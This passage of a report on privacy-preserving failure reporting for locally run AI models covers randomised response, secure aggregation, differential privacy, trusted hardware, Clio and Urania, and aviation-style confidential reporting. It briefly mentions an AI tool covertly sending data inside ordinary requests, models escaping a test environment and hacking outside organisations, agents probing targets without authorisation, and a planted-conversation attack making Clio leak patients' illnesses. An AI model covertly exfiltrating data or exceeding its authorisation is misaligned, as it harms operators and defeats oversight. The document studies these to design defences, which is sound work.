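A clinic could speed this up by running old letters through the model again. An archive of 20,000 letters would produce about ten summaries with missing allergies at once, and the program that checks summaries against patients' records could find them. But someone would first have to suspect that the model omits allergies. The clinic would be unlikely to build a check for a fault it had never imagined, such as a summary that confuses a patient's old dose with the new one. Local repair therefore works well for faults that are common or already suspected,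 but operators need to learn from each other about rare and unexpected ones.

### Which safeguards answer which fear

Some operators might share failures if the developer agreed to use the reports only to find and repair faults, and not to enforce its licence, identify competitors or train other products. An operator could sue if the developer broke this agreement, which addresses the fear of misuse by the developer. But the agreement would not bind a court or a government that demanded the data. Operators would also struggle to detect a breach, so the agreement would need outside audits and a public record of how the developer used the reports.

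Deletion protects better against court orders and re-identification, provided it happens before anyone asks for the data. Once the preservation order arrived in the OpenAI case, the company had to keep what it would otherwise have deleted. Early deletion also makes rare faults harder to find. If all 200 clinics reported every missing allergy, a developer that deleted reports after 30 days would have about 43 cases to compare at any time. With only 20 clinics, it would have about four. The developer could reduce this problem by turning each case into a test with an invented letter and then deleting the original.

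Revocable consent is most useful when the terms change after an operator has agreed to them. *Failure Modes of Public AI Data Flywheels* recommends numbered versions of the terms, a one-click way to withdraw, and a commitment to pass the withdrawal on to everyone who has received the data. The developer could then delete a stored report, but removing what a model had already learned from it would be much harder. Consent is also complicated when the data describe someone other than the operator, such as a clinic's patient. For a patient to withdraw, the clinic would have to record which report came from which patient, and that record would itself be sensitive.

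None of these safeguards would stop software from sending undisclosed information. China's vulnerability database advised organisations to monitor their network traffic, but the signal in Claude Code travelled inside ordinary requests, so a monitor that checked only which servers the program contacted would have missed it. Operators would be safer with a separate reporting program whose source code outsiders can inspect. The model could then run on a machine with no internet connection.

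## The case for sending statistics and leaving the records where they are

To repair a model, a developer needs to know how often a fault occurs and under what conditions, but seldom whose letter the model got wrong. Operators could therefore keep every record and send only statistics, such as how many summaries from each model version left out an allergy. A court could still order the developer to produce whatever it had, but that would not include the letters.

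Gascón and Raykova (2026), two Google researchers, explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* why developers want such figures. A developer can know that a model is running on millions of phones without knowing whether a translation model struggles with new regional slang, or whether people ignore suggested replies because they are correct but socially awkward.

Statistics can still expose individuals. A developer who knows the total for 200 clinics and the total for 199 of them can subtract to get the remaining clinic's count. Engineers have devised several ways to prevent this, which differ in whom the operator has to trust.

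### Randomised response

Randomised response protects an answer by making it unreliable before it leaves the device. Suppose a phone maker wants to count the phones whose user deleted an AI summary last week. Each phone sends its true answer, yes or no, with probability p, which is more than one half, and the opposite answer with probability 1 − p. If p is 3/4, a "yes" proves little about any one phone, because a phone whose true answer is "no" also sends "yes" a quarter of the time.

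The number epsilon (ε) measures the protection. A "yes" is p/(1 − p) times as likely to come from a phone whose true answer is "yes" as from one whose true answer is "no", and epsilon is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 3/4, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more protection. At p = 1/2, ε is zero and the answer is a coin toss that carries no information.

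The phone maker can remove the noise on average because it knows p. If π is the true share of phones with a "yes" and y is the share of "yes" answers received, then y will on average equal pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π). Solving for π gives the estimator:

estimated π = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 300 of 10,000 phones have a true "yes", the phone maker can expect 2,650 "yes" answers, of which 225 are true and 2,425 are false. The estimator converts this 26.5% back to the true 3%. In a single survey, however, chance typically moves the estimate by about 87 phones in either direction, or 29% of the true count. With a million phones and the same 3% share, the typical error would be about 870 in 30,000, or 2.9%. Randomised response therefore works best for common events on very large numbers of devices.

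Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) used this technique in *RAPPOR*, a system for collecting statistics from software on people's own computers. Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal the true answer. If a phone answered a question every day for 31 days with fresh randomness at p = 3/4, its more frequent answer would be the true one about 99.9% of the time. RAPPOR prevents this by randomising twice, as *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) explains. The device creates one noisy version of its data, keeps it permanently, and adds fresh noise to that version for each report, so someone who averages many reports can recover only the noisy version.

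The operator has to trust only the program that randomises the answers on its own machine. The remaining attack is sending false answers. In the example, each fake phone that always sends "yes" adds one and a half phones to the estimate on average, and nobody can tell a fake phone from an honest one.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives a server the exact sum of many contributions without revealing any single one. Each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

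Suppose clinics A, B and C have one, zero and two missing allergies to report. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 52. The clinics keep only the last two digits of every result, first adding 100 to any negative result until it is positive.

| Clinic | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | + 37 + 81 | 19 |
| B | 0 | − 37 + 52 | 15 |
| C | 2 | − 81 − 52 | 69 |

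The server adds 19, 15 and 69 to get 103 and keeps the last two digits, 03, which gives the correct total of 3. None of the three numbers reveals a clinic's count, because a random mask makes every two-digit number equally likely. Real systems use a much larger range. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the method to models trained on brain-wave recordings, uses 2³², or about 4.3 billion, instead of 100.

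If clinic C loses its connection before sending anything, the server has 19 and 15, which add up to 34 instead of the correct 1. The difference is the two masks that C would have subtracted. To prepare for this, each clinic split its secret key into pieces at the start and gave them to the others, so A and B can send the server their pieces of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, recalculates the masks 81 and 52, and subtracts them from the sum.

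This repair is risky if C was only slow, because C's number, 69, may arrive after the server has rebuilt C's key. The server could then remove the shared masks and read C's count of 2. Each clinic therefore also adds a private mask of its own, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) and *SAFELearning* (2021) explain. The other clinics help the server remove a clinic's private mask if its number arrived, or its shared masks if it did not, but never both for the same clinic.

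An operator has to trust that enough of the other contributors are honest. If A and B told the server their counts, the server could subtract them from the total to get C's. A dishonest server could also learn one real clinic's count by adding it to counts from 199 clinics it had invented. The protocol also hides mistakes and lies because, as *SAFELearning* points out, a server that can't see individual contributions will struggle to notice a false one.

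Secure aggregation has also been awkward to run. Google has used two generations of it at scale, but Gascón and Raykova report that phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages, which limited its use. *LightSecAgg* identifies rebuilding missing masks as a major bottleneck when there are many contributors.

### Noise added to the total

An exact total can give someone away even if nobody sees the contributions behind it. Differential privacy deals with this by limiting how much any one record can affect the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition in *Urania*. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

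Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the first limit fails, and many procedures set it to zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular letter is in the data. If δ is zero, a result published with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%. The maximum is 51% with ε = 0.04 and over 99% with ε = 5. Randomised response meets the same definition for each device separately, so it has an ε too.

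The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to protect a total. Let Δ be the most that one record can change the total. For a count of letters, Δ is 1. The mechanism adds a random number z, drawn from a distribution with the density

(ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|z| / Δ)

Small values of z are the most likely, and the probability falls rapidly as z gets larger. Adding or removing a record moves the true total by at most Δ, which changes the probability density of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

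The typical size of the noise is √2 × Δ/ε, however many people contribute. In the 10,000-phone example, with the same epsilon of 1.1, the typical error would be about 1.3 phones. With randomised response it was 87, because every phone had to add enough noise to hide its own answer.

The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If ε is 1 for each letter, a patient with ten letters in the data has a guarantee of only ε = 10. To protect patients instead, the designers would have to limit how many letters each patient contributes and add more noise. Epsilon also adds up over time, so ten results calculated from the same letters, each with ε = 1, have a combined epsilon of 10. A careful system sets a limit on the total and stops releasing results when it reaches that limit.

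With this method, whoever adds the noise sees the data first, so an operator must trust that party to keep the records safe, use them only for the agreed statistics, and actually add the noise. Combining the method with secure aggregation can avoid this problem. Each contributor adds a small amount of noise before masking its count, and together these amounts are enough to protect the total.

### Checking which program will read the data

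A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts the data in its memory so that even the owner of the computer shouldn't be able to read them, and it can prove to outsiders which program is running. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how a device checks this proof, known as attestation, in a system that runs on Intel hardware:

1. The company publishes the program for inspection, together with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
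2. The sealed environment produces a signed statement. It contains the hash of the program that is running, the hash of its settings, and the material needed to agree on an encryption key.
3. The device checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.
4. If everything matches, the device and the sealed environment agree on a secret key, and the device uses it to encrypt its data.

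This requires the program to be running when the device sends its data. Google wanted phones to upload at any time and servers to process the data later. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's solution, a key service that runs in its own sealed environment. The phone checks only the key service, then encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process the data, the privacy settings those programs must use, and how many times they may use each upload. The key service gives the decryption key only to programs on the list.

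The phone also uploads nothing unless the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. This stops Google from secretly giving one phone a weaker policy than the others. Outsiders can rebuild the programs from their published source code and confirm that the hashes match.

An operator who relies on this system must trust the chip maker and assume it isn't colluding with the company that runs the servers. Someone competent must also inspect the published code, because attestation shows only which program is running, not whether that program is safe. Attackers may still learn something from side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of the encrypted data, the time a program takes, or the order in which it reads memory. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet protect against these.

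They also explain how fake contributors could exploit a careless design. Google's system has to cap the number of categories that one upload can count towards, and it sets the cap at the 83rd percentile of the data. If it calculated that percentile exactly, an attacker could find out whether Alice's upload falls into one category or two by mixing it with 82 fake uploads that fall into one category and 17 that fall into two. Alice's upload would be the 83rd of 100, so the cap would equal her number of categories. The system prevents this by choosing the cap with a differentially private method.

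### Google's statistics from on-device AI

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the first use of this system to study generative AI, which Google announced on 30 October 2025. Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones, transcribes and summarises speech, and its developers wanted to know what people record. Users who turn on the "Improve for everyone" setting contribute some of their transcripts, which the phone encrypts before uploading.

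Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters assigns each transcript to a topic inside a sealed environment on an AMD processor. The system counts the topics, adds noise with ε = 1, and releases only the noisy totals to Google. In an invented example from Tandon's (2026) slides for *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a dictated note containing a client's name, address and insurance policy number adds one to the count for "Reminder". A rare topic, such as an encounter with aliens, never leaves the sealed environment.

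Google's developers can change the question they ask Gemma without weakening the privacy guarantee. Even if they wrote a question to single out one user, they would see only a total with enough noise to hide that user's answer.

Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate record. The two are equivalent only if each user uploads once. Someone who uploaded five transcripts separately could have a weaker guarantee, with ε = 5 instead of 1. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system group uploads by user and by week.

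According to Tandon, the system can process batches of roughly 100,000 inputs, but it runs only on ordinary processors. Models above 20 billion parameters run into serious speed and memory problems. Google intends to add support for graphics processors and its own AI chips, which would allow stronger models to process the inputs.

Recorder's published results cover topics, not failures. Lagzdin and Ramage say the same system could also run a model that grades the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. That would give a count of bad summaries written by a small model on people's own devices, which is very close to what the 200 clinics need.

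Gascón and Raykova announced a newer design on 27 May 2026. It performs secure aggregation inside a sealed environment, so an attacker who broke the hardware's protection would still find only encrypted contributions. Each phone sends a single message and can then disconnect. Small, changing committees of phones later help the server decrypt the total, but not the individual contributions, and noise is added to the total before it is decrypted. Users no longer depend entirely on the chip maker, but they need enough committee members to be honest.

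Google plans to use this design for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content without sending that content to Google. Google's engineers want to know how often the service's classifiers are right when they flag something. Because this measures how well on-device models work, SafetyCore is a better precedent for failure reporting than Recorder's topics. But the system can only add up numbers that the phones have already calculated, while Recorder's can send the text to a model on a server.

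### Summaries written by a language model

Counting requires someone to decide in advance what to count. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns that nobody has specified. It works on conversations that Anthropic already holds, so it limits what analysts see but not what the company collects. To find failures in small local models this way, operators would have to send their conversations to Anthropic or run a similar system themselves.

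Clio first uses a language model to summarise one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters. Another language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

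The system has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the model to leave private details out of the summaries, and again out of the cluster descriptions. It also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model reads the finished descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. They could not offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which is hard to apply to free text.

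In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. In spring 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers wrote the questions but saw only the clusters and totals. Anthropic's staff reviewed all the cluster descriptions before the researchers saw them, and altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study.

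Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that they could not identify anyone. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

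In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that they had filled with public conversations and invented medical ones. An attacker who knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom added specially written conversations that made the models reveal the patient's illness in a cluster description. This worked for up to 65% of the patients, and when the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The model meant to catch private information missed serious leaks.

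Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to plant their conversations or what the researchers would ask. Claude's traffic is also so large that a random sample would include few planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that some attackers already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. Kairouz also helped to develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

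For Claude, Anthropic has the stronger argument so far, because nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system. A system for pooling failure reports would be much easier to attack. If 200 clinics each sent a few conversations, there might be no random sampling, and one dishonest participant could contribute a noticeable share of the data. Annamalai and colleagues found that fewer conversations were vulnerable on average when the dataset was large.

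### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Urania follows Clio's general plan but gives its results a differential privacy guarantee. A differentially private algorithm chooses the cluster centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.

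A language model then writes a description from the keywords, without seeing the conversations. This step can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because nothing calculated from an already private result can reveal more than the result itself. An instruction hidden in a conversation may influence which keywords are chosen for that conversation, but it can't make the model copy another user's illness into the description.

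This protection made the results less detailed when Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania found about 3,700 clusters and captured 72% of the topics that a simplified version of Clio had found. With the strongest, it found about 300 clusters and captured 8%. Liu and colleagues call the strongest setting "high privacy", but the epsilons of its separate steps add up to 5. A language model rated Urania's summaries above the Clio-style ones in most comparisons, but when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

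Google has since used Urania with a much smaller epsilon. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. The study sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters with a total epsilon of at most 0.04, and no one read the prompts or looked at the images.

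The epsilon could be this small partly because clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations, so the noise that hides one conversation hardly affected the total. Random sampling also helps. If each conversation has a 1% chance of being sampled, an analysis with ε = 1.6 has an epsilon of only about 0.04 for any given conversation, provided nobody knows which ones were sampled. Even so, Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that noise prevented precise comparisons of some features, such as how many adjectives people used.

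Urania's privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who talks to Gemini about the same illness every day. Liu and colleagues leave protection across all of a user's conversations to future work. They also state that Urania doesn't address the risks of collecting conversations centrally. The noise in its reports doesn't help someone who doesn't trust Google with the original conversations.

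Systems with formal guarantees also tend to report one attribute at a time, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several of them. A developer might learn how many failures involved a certain model version and how many involved scanned letters, but not how many involved both.

### Whom the operator must trust

| Mechanism | Whom the operator must trust | Main remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
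| Randomised response | Its own reporting program | Sending false answers |
| Secure aggregation | Enough of the other contributors | Inventing contributors and subtracting their counts |
| Noise added to the total | Whoever adds the noise | Misusing or seizing the original records |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker and the people who inspect the code | Reading side channels |
| Clio | Anthropic, and the models that remove private details | Planting conversations |
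| Urania | Google, which holds the conversations | Misusing or seizing the stored conversations |

Every mechanism also requires operators to trust the program that collects the data on their machines. That program could send undisclosed information, as Claude Code did with its altered apostrophes, even if the count it reports is perfectly protected.

Strictly speaking, only randomised response and secure aggregation, with or without added noise, leave the records where they are. Recorder's transcripts leave the phone, although Google can't read them. A clinic whose contract forbids patient letters from leaving the building could not use Recorder's design, however good the encryption.

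If the letters stay in the clinic, the clinic has to identify the wrong summaries itself. Cheu and colleagues chose to send transcripts to a server partly because small models on phones are worse at such judgements and slow the device down. An automatic check against the patient's record would count missing allergies, but to find less obvious faults the clinic would have to rely on its staff or on a small model that may make the same mistakes as the one it is checking.

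## The case for confidential reports to a neutral body

A developer can't learn from a weekly count of missing allergies that every one of them was listed below the doctor's signature. Someone at the clinic who has seen the letters could explain this, but may not want the developer, a regulator or a patient's lawyer to know which clinic made the mistake. Supporters of a neutral body want a separate organisation to take the report, question the person who sent it, remove the names and pass on the lesson. Most such proposals copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA has run since 1976.

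### How a pilot's report becomes a public lesson

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

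The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that more people would report if the reports went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Linda Connell, who directed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that naming NASA as the recipient, instead of promising an unspecified "third party", built trust.

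In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed commercial pilot, describes a flying mistake he reported to NASA. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to remain clear of restricted airspace. Accascina thought the controller had cleared him to enter, and he clipped a corner of the airspace.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain what happens to a report like his:

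1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. An identification strip at the top holds the pilot's name and address, and the rest describes what happened.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Within five working days, two analysts read it and look for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards. They also group reports about the same event.
3. If the report deserves closer study, an analyst sorts it into standard categories and may telephone the pilot to clear up details.
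4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.
5. After a final check, the anonymous version goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original.

NASA publishes excerpts from the reports in a monthly newsletter. When a hazard is urgent, it alerts whoever can fix it, though it can't order the fix. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use.

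ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says the monthly total now usually exceeds 10,000, although it was only 8,846 in February 2026. ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

Reading so many reports takes a large expert staff. In 2023, an average of 408 arrived each working day. If both analysts assigned to a report spent ten minutes on it, the first reading alone would occupy 17 people full time.

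NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and their number is a poor guide to how often something goes wrong. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic kept aircraft on the ground. NASA says the reports helped shape several safety measures, including the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical moments, but concedes nobody can know how many accidents they have prevented.

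### What the pilot gets in return

Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish a pilot, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This doesn't help if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. For such cases the FAA offers a waiver. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

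- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when he or she knew or should have known of it

The pilot can use the returned strip as proof of filing. The FAA can waive the penalty and still record a violation, so a pilot who receives a waiver may have to wait five years to qualify for another, but can keep filing reports in the meantime.

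Confidentiality has exceptions. NASA leaves the names in when it forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The FAA says NASA has otherwise never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

Immunity can't be the only reason people report, because about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA. Some people want to warn others about a hazard.

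### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would apply this idea to AI. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published it as a draft for comment on 4 August 2026, a week after NVIDIA founded the alliance. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting, and the alliance already had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face had a recent reason to take part, because, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, OpenAI models that escaped a test environment had hacked it and other organisations.

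The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to join. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. They arise when an AI system:

- gains access to someone else's system, or exploits it, without authorisation
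- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report even if the AI system, or the people testing it, believed the target was simulated.

After an incident, members would have to preserve the prompts, the agent's record of its steps, its calls to other programs, and its identity, permissions and credentials. They would also keep a record of any human interventions. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

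| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks and recommended settings, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

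None of this was in force at the start of September 2026. The alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*), and Virtualization Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) called it "proposed".

SAFE is less like ASRS, the system it is modelled on, than its supporters suggest. Its required reports and preserved logs make it closer to an accident investigation. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents, but ASRS excludes accidents from its protection. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, would act as the "flight recorder" that experts examine afterwards. NASA's ASRS analysts, by contrast, work mainly from written reports and telephone calls.

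### How a clinic would fare

SAFE would probably not cover the clinics' missing allergies, because the events that members must report all concern security, and the omission involved no break-in or leak of confidential information. SAFE might still accept it as a near miss, since the Linux Foundation refers more broadly to "AI operational failures".

A different failure would qualify. Suppose a clinic's model can also send email, and on a Monday the staff discover that it has sent a patient's letter to a stranger. If the deadlines run from discovery and patients count as customers, the clinic must tell the patient by Thursday and report to SAFE by Friday. It must normally publish a preliminary account within a month, and must explain what it has fixed within three months. The clinic would have to do this on top of whatever the law already requires.

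The clinic would also need to have been recording prompts, permissions and emails before the mistake happened, which few small clinics are likely to do unless their vendor sets it up. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents for the web, points out in *what the evidence list actually defines* that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents an institution can recognise. TinyFish was writing about agent systems in general, but the problem would be worst for small operators, whose incidents are the least likely to leave a complete record. Clinics that did keep full logs would be storing more of their patients' private information.

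The alliance is open to industry, researchers and government, so a clinic could apply to join. The main obstacle is the work of learning the rules and writing the reports, which a vendor that serves 20 clinics could do more easily than a single clinic. The clinics could keep the logs on their own servers.

A clinic would have much less to do under a system closer to ASRS. A receptionist or nurse could write that a summary left out an allergy, and an analyst could phone to ask where the allergy appeared in the letter, which would stay at the clinic.

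Such a body could also connect cases that no single vendor would connect. If the 200 clinics together have ten faults a week, and staff notice one in five and report half of those, the neutral body receives one report a week and has ten cases after ten weeks. A vendor with only 20 of the clinics would need 100 weeks to collect ten. The reporting rate of half is a guess, and a lower rate would slow both down by the same factor.

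The analysts would still need to know that the cases involve the same original model. A clinic may know only the name of its vendor's product, so the neutral body would need to ask vendors which model each product contains. It would also have to decide when to delete the clinic's contact details. Once NASA returns the strip, it can't ask the pilot anything more, but a developer might need to ask about a fault months later. The clinic could avoid this problem by supplying a test case before its contact details are deleted.

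### Reporting without immunity

SAFE offers no safe harbour, so companies that disclose their own failures would get no legal protection for doing so. TinyFish argues that this will discourage honest reports. The draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that a member had preserved for SAFE. This fear is realistic, because OpenAI was ordered to produce ChatGPT logs in the copyright case against it. NASA has little to hand over because it destroys the original reports, while SAFE would require members to keep detailed evidence.

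The FAA set out the pilots' waiver in a circular that it says lacks the force of law, although TinyFish describes the waiver as statutory. Regulators could therefore offer something similar for AI without new legislation. But a pilot mainly has to worry about one regulator, while a clinic might need the same promise from a health regulator and a data protection authority. Neither could stop a patient from suing.

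A law could protect the reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. NASA and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) adapted ASRS for hospitals, where a statute strongly protected the VA's records from discovery. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* credits this protection and the two agencies' resources with helping the model grow in medicine. SAFE's members would need comparable protection for both the logs they keep and the reports they send.

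SAFE's supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but he said this before any member had to disclose anything embarrassing.

The value of near misses is a better argument for confidential reporting. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says near-miss reports will be the most useful, because nobody publicises an agent that tests a boundary and fails to cross it. He adds that the usual way of reporting software vulnerabilities doesn't suit agents, because their misbehaviour often has no patch. Near misses should also be safer to disclose, since nobody has suffered a loss to sue over.

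In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes from test environments. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without a report, but outsiders know little about an AI failure until the company discloses it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record".

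That reply doesn't explain why a company would contribute to the record, and the problem is harder with small local models. Immunity is most valuable to someone who expects to be caught. A controller may well see a pilot enter the wrong airspace, but a clinic whose model omits a patient's allergy will usually be the only one that could notice. Even a generous waiver might persuade few clinics to report unless reporting were very easy or helped them get the model fixed.

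### Who would control the findings

Accascina's own objection is about who would run SAFE. NASA is a public institution with no enforcement power and no commercial interest in what pilots report. SAFE's participants would govern it themselves, and the alliance would analyse the reports, according to SiliconANGLE. A competitor might therefore read a vendor's failure report, unless SAFE hired separate staff and kept members away from the raw reports.

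The drafters anticipated part of this objection and recommended that SAFE operate neutrally, so that no vendor or segment of the industry controls its findings, and treat open and proprietary systems alike. About a month after the draft appeared, the Linux Foundation took over the alliance from NVIDIA and presented itself as a neutral home for it, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*.

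The move reduces NVIDIA's control but doesn't give public institutions any. The alliance also campaigns for open models, so it would have an interest in playing down any SAFE reports that showed these models failing unusually often.

Accascina warns in CircleID that public institutions will find it hard to gain influence later, because a pilot phase will already have settled what counts as an incident and who trusts whom. He compares SAFE with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. ICANN grew out of a 1998 US government proposal, and in his view its international legitimacy caught up with its role only when the US gave up oversight in 2016. He would let bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, help design SAFE's categories and tests, but without a veto or access to confidential reports.

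He also wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default. A company could correct errors in a finding and point out specific dangers in publishing it, but could not decide alone to keep it secret. Publication matters more to most clinics than a seat on SAFE's board, because a vendor that had never heard of SAFE's meetings could still download a published test and run it on its own version of the model.

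ASRS shows that a neutral body doesn't have to be completely separate from the organisations it serves. According to NASA (2017), the FAA funds much of ASRS's work and advises NASA on how to run it, while NASA protects the system's independence by paying for its director. Pilots accept this because the FAA can't find out who sent a report. AI developers could also help pay for a neutral body, as long as they couldn't identify reporters or block its findings. An existing organisation could take on the role. NASA already runs a similar system for railway workers, and a health agency might do the same for clinics.

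### Sharing among large developers

A neutral body can get a model repaired only if the model's developer responds to its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published SAFE, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it was unclear how much support the draft would attract. For small models, cooperation from Google and Alibaba would matter more, because so many operators run versions of their Gemma and Qwen models.

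Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The Forum admits only companies that build such models, so neither a clinic nor its software vendor would qualify.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could help by agreeing on a common format for failure reports, but its founders have not publicly promised small operators a way to submit them. For now, the other large developers would learn of a fault in a clinic's copy of Gemma only if Google knew about it and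 chose to tell them.

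## The case for a legal duty to report

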